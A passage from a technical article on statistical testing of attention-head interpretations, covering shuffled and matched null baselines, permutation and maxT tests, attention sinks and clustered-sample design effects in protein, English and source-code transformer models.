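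| Phenylalanine | 3.9% | 12-3 | 22.7% | 12-1 | 6.7% |
| Threonine | 5.4% | 12-7 | 19.0% | 10-4 | 9.0% |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9% | 11-7 | 16.2% | 11-4 | 11.8% |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 11-7 | 7.1% | 12-1 | 9.2% |

For 16 of the 20 amino acids, at least one head has more than a quarter of its high-attention pairs directed to that amino acid. Vig and colleagues report that the top head for each of the 20 differs significantly from the background, with p-values below 0.00001 after the Bonferroni correction. But for glutamine, the best shuffled head scores higher than the best real one.

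The shuffled scores show how far the best of many heads can rise above the background by chance. For each of the 20 amino acids, the top shuffled head scores about 1.5 to 7 times the background. Most shuffled heads should score close to the background, but the table reports only the highest score.

As an illustration, suppose all 144 heads have exactly 100 high-attention pairs, the minimum that Vig and colleagues allow, and that each pair independently has a 3.8% chance of ending at a glutamine. The probability that a given head scores 9% or more is about 1.4%. The probability that at least one head does is

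$$1-(1-0.014)^{144}\approx 0.87.$$

The best head would typically score 9% or 10%, much like the 9.2% in the table.

The same calculation predicts a best shuffled score of about 8% for histidine, which has a background of 2.7%, but the actual figure is 5.4%, so most real heads must have more than 100 pairs. The high score for glutamine probably comes from one of the sparser heads, whose scores vary most.

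That would also explain how the real head can be significant and still score below the best shuffled one. With a score of 7.1%, head 11-7 needs roughly 900 or more high-attention pairs to reach the reported p-value, which puts its score at least 5 standard errors above the background. A head with 100 such pairs and a score of 9% is less than 3 standard errors above it. The shuffled score comes from head 12-1, so it is little evidence of whether head 11-7 has a weak preference for glutamine. A test for that preference should compare head 11-7 with many shuffles of its own weights.

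Head 11-7 is also the top head for glutamic acid, a close chemical relative of glutamine. Four other heads are each the top head for two amino acids. For example, 12-8 is the top head for arginine and lysine, which are both positively charged, and 12-3 is the top head for phenylalanine and tyrosine, which both contain a ring. Some heads seem to respond to a chemical group more than to a single amino acid.

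### From one shuffle to a permutation test

Vig and colleagues report one shuffled score for each amino acid. A permutation test uses many shuffles and computes the p-value as (b + 1)/(R + 1), where b is the number of the R shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one. With a single shuffle, the p-value is 1 for glutamine and 0.5 for every other amino acid. The difference between 98.3% and 7.6% is clear without a formal test, but one shuffle is not enough to decide close cases.

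The added ones matter because the simpler formula b/R gives a p-value of zero when the real score beats every shuffled score, which would mean that the result was impossible by chance. If a head has no relation to the property, its real score is another draw from the same distribution as the shuffled scores. Each of the R + 1 scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the real score comes first with probability 1/(R + 1).

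Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how many false positives this can produce when there are many tests. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had a real effect. All 30 would pass the Bonferroni correction, because zero is below any cut-off. With 100 shuffles and 144 heads unrelated to the property, one or two heads would pass.

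A second problem is that the published comparison involves the best head. A suitable test therefore has to account for the choice of the best one from 144. The maxT method, which Westfall and Young published in 1993, does this by recording the highest score in each shuffle. For attention heads it would work as follows:

1. For each token in each protein, draw one random rearrangement of the positions and apply it to that token's weights in all 144 heads.
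2. Compute the 144 shuffled scores and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this R times to obtain R maxima.
4. For each head, count the maxima that equal or exceed its real score. If there are b of them, its p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1).

These p-values need no Bonferroni correction. If no head is related to the property, the highest real score comes from the same distribution as the highest scores from the shuffles, so it has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. No other head can get a smaller p-value, so the chance that any head gets a false positive is also at most 5%. The test can reach 0.05 with 19 shuffles, whereas separate tests with a Bonferroni correction need 2,879.

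Shuffling every head in the same way preserves the similarities between heads, so two nearly identical heads stay nearly identical and including both hardly raises the maximum. Shuffling each head separately, as Vig and colleagues did, would remove that similarity and usually make the test stricter than it needs to be.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, uses a small example of five car models to test whether fuel economy correlates with any of ten other variables. The five cars can be ordered in 120 ways. When each variable has its own permutation test, the smallest p-value is 1/60, which the Bonferroni correction raises to 1/6. With the maxT method, a correlation has to exceed 0.931 to be significant at the 10% level, and two do, at 0.953 and 0.941.

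The raw alignment score is a poor statistic for attention heads because the sparsest heads will produce most of the maxima. If the 9.2% for glutamine is typical, head 11-7 would fail a maxT test on raw scores, no matter how many high-attention pairs it has. Subtracting each head's expected score from its raw score and dividing by the standard error would put the heads on a common scale. Hemerik notes that the method also works with p-values instead of scores, which would have a similar effect.

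### A recent permutation test on attention rows

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use a full permutation test within rows. They add an instruction to the start of a prompt, such as to play someone afraid of marriage, and measure the attention from a token near the end to the instruction. They then shuffle that token's attention weights 500 times in each head and count the head as significant if its p-value is below 0.01.

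They exclude the token itself and the prompt's first token from the shuffle. The first token is an attention sink, meaning that it attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. If its weight were shuffled, it would sometimes land on the instruction and produce a high score unrelated to the instruction. The same could happen in proteins with the separator token, which often receives large weights. Excluding these weights before the shuffle avoids the problem, but excluding the positions afterwards does not.

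Davarmanesh and colleagues calculate the p-value as b/R rather than (b + 1)/(R + 1). By Phipson and Smyth's formula, a test with 500 permutations and a cut-off of 0.01 then has a false positive rate of 6/501, or about 1.2%. Adding the ones would lower the rate to 5/501, or just under 1%. The difference matters little here, because Davarmanesh and colleagues use the results only to rank layers by how often their heads are significant.

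The row shuffle has the more serious limitation. The instruction always comes at the start of the prompt, so a head that attends more to early positions could pass the test without responding to the instruction's meaning. More shuffles would not reveal this, because every shuffle removes the preference for early positions.

### Binding sites or cysteine?

The same ambiguity affects head 11-6 in TapeBert, which may be detecting functionally important positions or the amino acid cysteine. Of its high-attention pairs, 49% go to binding sites, against a background of 4.8%, and 64% go to modified positions, against a background of 0.8%. But 83.2% also go to cysteine, which makes up only 1.3% of the amino acids.

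Two cysteines can form a disulfide bond, which links distant parts of a protein, and cysteines often hold metal ions in place. Some of these roles may count as modifications in the labels, which Vig and colleagues took from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. According to *The RCSB protein data bank*, the archive identifies modifications with software from the BioJava project. The software's catalogue has more than 400 types of modification, and according to *BioJava* these include disulfide bonds and metal binding. Gao, Prlić and colleagues (2017), in *BioJava-ModFinder*, list cross-links as one of its three main categories. If the labels cover these types, a head that only finds cysteines will also find many modified positions.

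Later research supports the idea that heads select amino acids by type. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how the protein model ESM-3 fills in a hidden amino acid when the surrounding segment occurs twice in the protein. They found 149 heads that consistently mattered for the task and grouped them by attention pattern. One group, of 43 heads, favoured particular amino acids. These heads contributed less than the ones that located the matching position in the other copy, but the model did use them. A head's preference for one amino acid can therefore help a model make predictions even if it has nothing to do with binding.

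Vig and colleagues ask whether heads have "memorized" particular amino acids or have learned properties that go with them. They measured how similarly each pair of amino acids attracts attention across TapeBert's heads, then compared the results with a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The correlation was 0.73, and it fell to −0.02 after the row shuffle.

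This is good evidence that the heads' attention to amino acids follows chemical similarity, but it does not show that head 11-6 distinguishes cysteines in binding sites from other cysteines.

### The type-matched background

A better background frequency would take the head's preference for cysteine into account. Let $w_a$ be the share of its high-attention pairs that end at amino acid a, and let $q_a$ be the proportion of amino acids of that type that have the property. A head that chooses its targets by type alone would have an expected score of

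$$B=\sum_a w_a q_a.$$

For head 11-6, $w_a$ is 0.832 for cysteine. If 20% of cysteines were in binding sites, B would be about 17%, and the actual score of 49% would be strong evidence of something beyond amino acid type. If 58% of cysteines were in binding sites, B would be about 49%, and the preference for cysteine would explain the whole score. The ordinary background of 4.8% is compatible with either percentage of cysteines.

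For modified positions, the published frequencies allow a tighter check. Modified positions make up 0.8% of the dataset and cysteines about 1.3%. Even if every modified position were a cysteine, only 0.8/1.3, or about 62%, of cysteines would be modified. A preference for cysteine would then produce a score of at most 0.832 × 0.62, or about 51%, which is less than the actual 64%. (The cysteine figures come from a different set of proteins, so this is approximate.)

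The check, which appears to show that the head tracks more than cysteine, assumes that the head is equally active in all kinds of protein. The shuffled results suggest that it isn't. Head 11-6 is also the top shuffled head for cysteine, at 9.3%, although the shuffle removes any preference for cysteine within a protein. The formula for the expected shuffled score implies that the head's high-attention pairs are mostly in proteins where about 9% of the amino acids are cysteines, seven times the usual rate. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because even if all 144 heads had only 100 pairs each, the chance that any of them would reach 9% is about one in a thousand.

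Disulfide bonds hold many cysteine-rich proteins together, so the proportion of modified cysteines may be much higher in these proteins than in the dataset as a whole. If it were 90%, a preference for cysteine alone would give a score of about 75%. The type-matched background therefore has to use frequencies from each protein:

$$B=\frac{\sum_x\sum_a n_{xa}\,q_{xa}}{\sum_x\sum_a n_{xa}}.$$

Here $n_{xa}$ is the number of high-attention pairs in protein x that end at amino acid a, and $q_{xa}$ is the proportion of a residues in protein x that have the property. The published figures are not detailed enough to calculate this, so it is unclear whether head 11-6 tracks function or cysteine.

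### Many pairs, one target

Even with the right background, the pairs are not independent. In one of Vig and colleagues' illustrations, much of head 7-1's attention in an HIV protein goes to a single amino acid, at position 27, where drugs bind. Each token that attends strongly to that amino acid adds a high-attention pair, and all these pairs share the same target.

If every token in a protein of 100 amino acids gives its one large attention weight to the same position, the head has 100 high-attention pairs, enough to meet the minimum. If that position is a binding site, the head scores 100%, and the z-test puts this more than 40 standard errors above the background. But a head with a single target chosen at random would get the same score 4.8% of the time.

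The row shuffle has the same weakness. It scatters the 100 weights over the protein, so the shuffled scores stay close to the background and the real score is higher than all of them.

The evidence for glutamine may also be weaker than it looks. If head 11-7 has 900 high-attention pairs but each target receives 20 of them, there are only 45 distinct targets. The standard error is then about 2.9 percentage points, so a score of 7.1% is little more than one standard error above the 3.8% background.

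### Shuffling labels within each type

A different shuffle controls for both the preference for one amino acid and the shared targets. It keeps the attention weights fixed and shuffles the property labels within each protein, but only among amino acids of the same type, so a cysteine can swap labels with another cysteine but not with a glycine. This preserves the head's preference for cysteine, and all the pairs that end at the same target gain or lose the label together.

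Suppose a protein has four cysteines, two of them in binding sites, and a head sends 50 high-attention pairs to one of those two, for a score of 100%. If the binding-site labels are shuffled among the four cysteines, that cysteine keeps a label half the time and the score is still 100%, so the p-value is about 0.5. If the same thing happened in ten such proteins, the probability that the head's attention would land on a labeled cysteine in all ten by chance would be 1 in 1,024. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of proteins and targets, whereas the row shuffle would have counted all 500 pairs.

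A drawback of this method is that some proteins contribute no information. If a protein has only one cysteine, or if all its cysteines have the label, rearranging the labels changes nothing. The method might not be able to test a head that is mostly active in proteins where nearly every cysteine is modified. A stronger result from the row shuffle would not overcome this limit of the data.

*From Table to Cell* (2026) already uses matched nulls of this kind to test whether a model attends to the relevant cells of a data table. It keeps the attention fixed and moves the labels that mark the relevant cells, first anywhere in the table, then only within rows, and then only within columns. The number of marked cells stays the same, so a model cannot beat these nulls just by concentrating its attention on a few cells.

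A matched null can also score high. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) tests whether measurements of a model's internal activity help predict where attention sinks will appear. Its null shuffles these measurements between prompts within the same model and layer. The predictor's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.916 with the real measurements and 0.852 on average with the shuffled ones. None of the 1,000 shuffles exceeded 0.893, so the p-value was 1/1,001. The measurements contain information about individual prompts, but matching them to the right prompt improves average precision by only about 0.06.

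## Grammatical relations in English: word distance and the sentence as the unit of evidence

In English, grammatically related words tend to be close together. An adjective usually comes directly before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word will link many adjectives to their nouns without responding to grammar. Vig and colleagues could avoid this problem in proteins by ignoring pairs fewer than six positions apart. Researchers who study language can't, because most of the relations they look for are between nearby words.

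The relations come from dependency parsing, which links every word in a sentence except one (the root) to a single parent word. In "the old dog chased cats", the parent of "old" is "dog", and the parent of both "dog" and "cats" is "chased". Each link has a type, such as subject, direct object or adjectival modifier.

### Rules that always pick the same distance

In 2019, three groups of researchers compared attention heads with a rule that uses only word distance. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight, without setting a threshold, and checked whether the two were in the grammatical relation being tested.

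*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested the 144 heads of BERT-Base on Wall Street Journal articles. The baseline for each type of relation was the best fixed offset, such as always picking the next word. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) used a similar baseline for the 384 heads of BERT-Large and added a copy of the network with random weights. Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of each link, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Clark and colleagues.

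| Relation | Clark: best head | Clark: fixed distance | Htut: best head | Htut: fixed distance | Htut: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Adverbial modifier | 48.8% | 40.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 11.8% |
| Adjectival modifier | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |

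The random network is a much weaker baseline than the distance rule. For adjectives, the best head of BERT-Large scores 84.0%, compared with 11.1% for random weights, but a rule that uses only a fixed word distance reaches 78.7%. For direct objects, the head scores more than twice as high as the rule, so distance cannot explain the head's score.

Individual attention heads specialize in particular grammatical relations. In Clark and colleagues' test, the best single head for all relations together found 34.5% of the words' syntactic parents, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word.

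Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models instead of BERT. They examined the encoder, which reads the English sentence, and called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of always guessing the most common distance. This could mean 10% of the baseline or ten percentage points, and the difference matters for weak relations. On one dataset, the best head for linking adverbs to their verbs scored 52% against a baseline of 46%, so it passes only if the 10% is relative to the baseline.

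Scores also depend on the type of text. The best head for connecting verbs to their subjects scored 45% in a model trained on a standard translation dataset and 77% in one trained on film subtitles. The distance rule's score also rose, from 35% to 45%. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model must attend more to this relation in subtitles, which contain far more first- and second-person subjects.

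Small samples can make such differences look more reliable than they are. Htut and colleagues report that further training on a reasoning task improved BERT's best score for clausal subjects (as in "what she said surprised him") from 48.1% to 63.0%. Every score they give for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test data contain only 27 examples and that the improvement would be four examples. Even if the better model kept all of the original's correct answers, the probability that all four changes would be improvements by chance is 1/16.

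### The distance-matched background

The best fixed-distance rule sets an upper limit on the accuracy a head can achieve from distance alone. Suppose a head picks distance $d$ with probability $w_d$, regardless of the words, and a fraction $g_d$ of the pairs at that distance have the relation. Its expected accuracy is $\sum_d w_d g_d$, which cannot exceed the largest $g_d$, the accuracy of the best fixed-distance rule. A head that clearly beats this rule must be using information other than distance.

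But a head can fall short of that limit and still respond to grammar. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how often two tokens in Wikipedia sentences are in any dependency relation. The probability was 42% for adjacent tokens, 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. If a head attends only to tokens five apart, and 21% of the pairs it attends to are in a dependency relation, its rate is three times what distance alone predicts. Comparing the head only with the best fixed-distance rule, which scores 42%, would hide this.

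The distance-matched background compares each head with the distances it actually uses. If $n_d$ is the number of the head's high-attention pairs at distance d, then

$$B_{\text{dist}}=\frac{\sum_d n_d\,g_d}{\sum_d n_d}.$$

A head might have 600 high-attention pairs at distance 1, 300 at distance 5 and 100 at distance 10. Its matched background would be 0.6 × 42% + 0.3 × 7% + 0.1 × 2%, or 27.5%. The ordinary background is about 7% for the average sentence in Vig and Belinkov's data, because a sentence of L tokens has L − 1 dependency links among L(L − 1)/2 possible pairs, a proportion of 2/L. A score of 27% would be nearly four times the ordinary background but no better than distance alone predicts.

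This happened in the language model GPT-2 small. Of its 144 heads, the one whose attention aligned best with dependency relations scored 0.42. That head attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Its score is six times the ordinary background but equal to the matched background, so the score is no evidence that the head responds to grammar.

Another possible simple explanation is that a head combines distance with word type. Determiners take a parent shortly after them, while objects usually come after their verbs. An early parsing study, *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar*, used a baseline that assigned each word a part of speech and then picked the parent at the most common distance for that part of speech. This baseline found 41.9% of parents, compared with 34.5% for BERT's best all-round head, although the two studies label dependencies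 differently. To test whether a head does more than follow such a rule, $g_d$ has to be calculated separately for each part of speech.

Studies of larger models still use distance-based baselines. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) compares its results with a prediction made from the distance between two words plus a little random noise.

### The sieve bias test

Pande and colleagues criticised the earlier work for relying on averages without a test of significance, and for using different rules for different kinds of head. They proposed using one score for all roles, the ratio described in the introduction. For each token t in an input I, they define a sieve S, the set of tokens to which a head with a given role should attend. The sieve bias is

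$$\beta(t,I)=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{tj}}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I}\alpha_{tj}}.$$

The denominator is the even share, 1/|I|, so in an input of 30 tokens, a weight of 0.1 on a one-token sieve gives a bias of 3.

Pande and colleagues tested four roles. Syntactic heads attend to grammatically related words, local heads to words within two positions, delimiter heads to the markers at the start and end of sentences, and block heads to tokens in the same sentence. They trained BERT-Base further on four language tasks, ran 1,000 inputs for each task, and tested the null hypothesis that a head's mean bias was at most τ = 3. With sample mean $\bar\beta$ and standard deviation s, the one-tailed test uses

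$$z=\frac{\bar\beta-3}{s/\sqrt{1000}},$$

and a head gets the role if the p-value is below 0.05, which requires z to exceed about 1.64.

With 144 heads and four roles, each task involves 576 tests, except the one task whose inputs are single sentences, which involves 432. Pande and colleagues describe no correction for running this many tests. If every head had a true mean of exactly 3, about 29 of the 576 tests would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance cut-off to 0.000087, or a z of about 3.75.

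The correction would probably change few results. Only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95, and nearly all the rest were close to 0 or 1. If heads are about as common just above the cut-off as they are around it, about 1% of the tests have a z between 1.64 and 3.75 and would change.

Pande and colleagues treat the two peaks as a sign that the test gives clear answers, but a large sample produces two peaks even when heads do not fall into two groups. Suppose the true means are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation across inputs is 2. The standard error is then 2/√1000, or 0.063. Only the 2% of heads with means within about 0.1 of the cut-off would have p-values between 0.05 and 0.95, which is close to the real figure. The peaks show that the test is precise, but the line between a syntactic head and an ordinary one could still be arbitrary.

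The researchers also chose τ after looking at the scores. The average bias over all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, which they rounded up to 3. They gave the clear separation of the p-values as a second reason. One head has little influence on an average over thousands of scores, so choosing τ this way hardly affects the error rate of any single test. However, it means that a head is assigned a role for being more biased than a typical head in this model. A cut-off of 2, which Pande and colleagues also call reasonable, would assign roles to more heads.

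A cut-off of 3 is also harder to meet for some roles than for others. In an input of two equally long sentences, a head that keeps all its attention within the current sentence has a bias of only 2. Pande and colleagues still report block heads, and the formula alone does not explain how those heads passed the cut-off.

The main problem with the grammar test is that it compares each head with attention spread evenly over the input. In Clark and colleagues' data, the word after an adjective is the noun it modifies 68% of the time. In a 30-token input, a head that puts all its weight on the next word would therefore have an average bias of about 20 from adjectives to their nouns, and would easily pass as syntactic. The results fit this concern. On average, 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% across the four tasks, and the local and syntactic scores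 had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85.

Pande and colleagues give the same explanation, that many related words are close together. The score would separate the two roles better if the weight on the related word were divided by the average weight that the head gives to words at the same distance. The next-word head would then have a bias of 1.

### Delimiter tokens and attention sinks

Attending to delimiters, which is not a grammatical role, was the most common role in Pande and colleagues' results, with an average of 73.4% of heads passing as delimiter heads. The test is fairly easy to pass, since in an input of 30 tokens with three delimiters, 30% of the attention is enough for a bias of 3. But the share is often much higher. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to the separator token.

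Two findings by Clark and colleagues support the idea that the separator is a resting place, or "no-op", for attention. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also measured how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's predictions. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator had very little effect.

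In models that process text from left to right, the attention sink is usually the first token. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, found that GPT-2 gives 40% of its attention to the first token, but only 0.3% on average to each of the next three. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the first token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt. About 80% of that model's heads give that token an average weight above 0.3, which is also the usual threshold for a high-attention pair.

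Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks stop a deep network from blending its tokens too much. They examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. The vector the head reads from the start marker is very small, so attending there adds almost nothing to the current token's representation.

Counting attention weights on the separator can change a head's score severalfold. For example, a head might process 1,000 words and, for 800 of them, put its only large weight on the separator. For the other 200, its large weight is on another word, which is grammatically related in 120 cases. The head scores 12% if the separator weights are counted and 60% if they are excluded.

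| Treatment of the separator | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a target | 120/1,000 | 12% |
| Drop pairs that end at it | 120/200 | 60% |
| Ignore it and take the largest remaining weight, if this is right for 80 of the 800 resting words | (120 + 80)/1,000 | 20% |

The 60% covers only cases where the head is active, while the 12% also includes cases where it is inactive. Both are correct, but a comparison between heads or models needs to use the same method throughout. Clark and colleagues use the third method and note that ignoring the special tokens makes little difference for most heads, probably because they score each head only on words that have the relation in question, where a specialised head is more likely to be active.

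Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can also raise a weight from far below the threshold to above it, so the pair counts as high-attention. If a word's attention weights are 0.90 on the separator and 0.06 on a verb, removing the separator and rescaling raises the weight on the verb to 0.6.

Excluding the sink is also harder when it is a real word. When Vig and Belinkov ran sentences through GPT-2, 57% of all attention went to the first tokens, which they excluded. English sentences often begin with their subject, as in "She left early". Counting the first token would therefore make a head that attends to it by default appear to track subjects, but excluding it discards many real links between verbs and subjects. If the model was trained with a start marker, the researcher can add one before the first word so that the default attention goes there, then exclude the marker without losing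 any words.

### Ten pairs from one sentence

Pande and colleagues' test uses the number of inputs as its sample size, so a long sentence with many strong weights still counts as one observation. This is a clear advantage over the z-test on high-attention pairs, which counts each pair as new evidence even though pairs from the same sentence share its vocabulary, its structure and any mistakes in its labels.

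The labels alone can create strong dependence, because researchers often get them from an automatic parser. In *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar*, the parser with the fewest errors per sentence found the right parent for 92.6% of words. The test sentences averaged about 19 words. If errors were independent, about 24% of sentences that long would have no errors, but 47% had none. Differences in sentence length account for part of the gap. The rest comes from clustered errors, since one misread phrase can give several words the wrong parent.

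As with the coin tosses in the introduction, a total varies more when its parts tend to agree, so a test that assumes independence gives p-values that are too small. The size of the error depends on the number of pairs per sentence, m, and the correlation between two pairs from the same sentence, ρ. If each pair has variance σ², the total for one sentence has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

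The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey researchers use for samples drawn in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends the same reasoning for repeated answers to one question. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 10 pairs per sentence and a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 10,000 pairs carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. If ρ were 0, all 10,000 would count as independent observations, and if it were 1, there would be only 1,000, one per sentence.

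Suppose a head has those 10,000 pairs and scores 44%, against a distance-matched background of 42%. Treating the pairs as independent gives z ≈ 4.1 and a p-value of about 0.00003, which is below the Bonferroni cut-off for 144 heads. Once the design effect is included, z falls to about 2.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.02, which is above the cut-off.

When sentences differ in length, the m in the formula should be $\sum m_k^2/\sum m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number of pairs in sentence k. If half the sentences have 5 pairs and half have 15, the average is still 10, but m is 12.5, which raises the design effect to 4.45.

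The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but similar values occur in related data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the uncertainty of language models' scores on 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping of versions by problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. For 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error, so the questions carried as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

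### Resampling whole sentences

Researchers do not need to know ρ if they resample whole sentences. This is a form of the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data. For an attention head, it has four steps:

1. Draw sentences at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset.
2. Keep all the high-attention pairs of each sentence together, and include them twice if the sentence comes up twice.
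3. Calculate the head's score minus its distance-matched background.
4. Repeat several thousand times and use the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty.

Pairs from one sentence enter or leave a resample together, so the spread across resamples reflects any correlation between them. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples groups in this way for language-model evaluations. If several sentences come from one article, the article is a safer unit because its sentences share a topic and style. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum for a related method.

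A permutation test can also treat the sentence as the unit. The early parsing study compared two parsers by randomly swapping their outputs for whole sentences, 10,000 times, and counting how often the difference in error rates was at least as large as the observed difference. If a single badly parsed sentence had caused the whole difference, the swapped data would match it about half the time. The same procedure could test whether a head beats a fixed-distance rule.

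A researcher could also test for a relation beyond distance by pairing each sentence's attention with the dependency links of another sentence of the same length. This keeps the typical distances, the rule of one parent per word, and the grouping of word pairs by sentence. It removes the connection between the attention and the words that the links join.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, resampled whole sentences to test whether GPT-2 small uses its grammatical heads. They chose four heads that often attend from verbs to their subjects, which earlier researchers had identified using Voita and colleagues' 10% margin. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", in which the nearest noun is not the subject. They forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun ("bed") and measured whether the model still preferred a continuation that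 suits the flower ("blooming") to one that suits the bed ("made").

A score of 1 means the model continues as if the flower were the only noun, and a score of 0 means it continues as if the bed were. The average was 0.94 before the change and 0.72 after it, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

Timkey and Linzen then repeated the change on random sets of four other heads, drawing one set and resampling the sentences in each of 100,000 rounds. The other heads had the larger effect on the choice between the two continuations in 12.3% of rounds, and on the full range of possible next words in 3.5%. Only the second result passes their 5% cut-off. With a Bonferroni correction for the two measures, the cut-off would be 2.5% and neither would pass. They suggest that the model may also carry information about the subject by other routes, so that a head can track a grammatical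 relation without being necessary for it.

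## Syntax in source code: how the threshold can decide the answer

Programming languages have exact grammars, so a parser can label a program's structure without the errors that parsers of English make. It produces an abstract syntax tree, which groups tokens under nodes for the constructs they belong to. In the assignment `x = y`, for example, all three tokens are children of one assignment node. Even with reliable labels, studies of the same model disagree about how well its attention follows syntax, partly because they use different thresholds.

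### The protein score applied to code

*What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) applied Vig and colleagues' alignment score to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models with 144 heads each, trained on code in six programming languages. A pair of tokens has the property if they share a parent in the syntax tree. The paper copied most of the protein set-up, including the threshold of 0.3, the minimum of 100 high-attention pairs per head and the limit of 512 tokens. The sample was 5,000 code snippets from the training data.

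CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, scored 67.25%, and GraphCodeBERT's best head, in layer 12, scored 59%. Wan and colleagues conclude that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers.

They report no background frequency, significance test or shuffled baseline for these scores. They do use baselines when they rebuild syntax trees from CodeBERT's attention. The rebuilt trees get an overlap score of 45.4 out of 100, compared with 16.9 for random trees and 26.4 for trees that always branch to the right.

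The background frequency is probably low. If every token in a 100-token snippet shared a parent with five others, about 5% of the possible pairs would have the property, so attention to random positions probably doesn't explain a score of 67%. Distance is a more plausible explanation. In a list such as `[a, b, c]`, any two tokens two places apart have the same parent, so a head that always attends two tokens ahead would do well there. A distance-matched background would show how much of the score this explains.

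### Does the head respond to position or content?

Wan and colleagues took two precautions against heads that respond only to position. They state that they do not count adjacent tokens as related, so a head that always attends to the next token cannot score well. They also calculate each head's variability, a measure that Vig and Belinkov devised for GPT-2:

$$\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i,j}\left|\alpha_{ij}(x)-\bar\alpha_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_x\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

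Here $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is the average weight from position i to position j over all snippets, and the sums cover only the first ten tokens of each snippet. A head with the same weights in every snippet has a variability of 0. If all of token 3's weight goes to token 1 in half the snippets and to token 2 in the other half, both weights differ from their average by 0.5 in every snippet, and the variability for that token is 0.5.

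In GPT-2, the previous-token head that aligned best with dependency relations had a variability of only 0.004, which correctly marked it as positional. Wan and colleagues classify CodeBERT's top head as content-dependent.

The measure is harder to interpret in CodeBERT. In GPT-2, the tenth token always divides its attention among ten positions, but in CodeBERT every token can attend to the whole snippet, so the weights also depend on the snippet's length. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over each snippet, and half the snippets have 50 tokens and half have 150. Its weights are 0.02 in the short snippets and 0.0067 in the long ones, which gives a variability of 0.25 even though its weights don't depend on content. Wan and colleagues report a variability of 0.25 for a head that spreads its attention roughly evenly.

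A head can also respond to content without responding to syntax. For example, a head that attends to the nearest comma would have high variability, and its attention would often match the syntax tree, because the commas in a list have the same parent as the items.

### Precision and recall

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that the 0.3 threshold led earlier researchers to misleading conclusions. They treat a head's high-attention pairs as predictions of which tokens are related. Precision, which is the same as the alignment score, is the proportion of these predictions that are correct. Recall is the proportion of related pairs that are among the predictions. The F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

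For example, suppose a snippet of 50 tokens has 100 related pairs, counting each direction separately.

| Threshold | High-attention pairs | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% | 38% |

The head and its weights are the same in both rows. At a threshold of 0.3, most of the head's predictions are right, but it misses 93 of the 100 related pairs. At 0.05, it finds four times as many related pairs, but half its predictions are wrong.

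Anand and colleagues found the same trade-off in 3,000 Python snippets. At a threshold of 0.3, precision was high and recall was very low. For most heads the F-score peaked at a threshold of about 0.05, which they used for the rest of their analysis.

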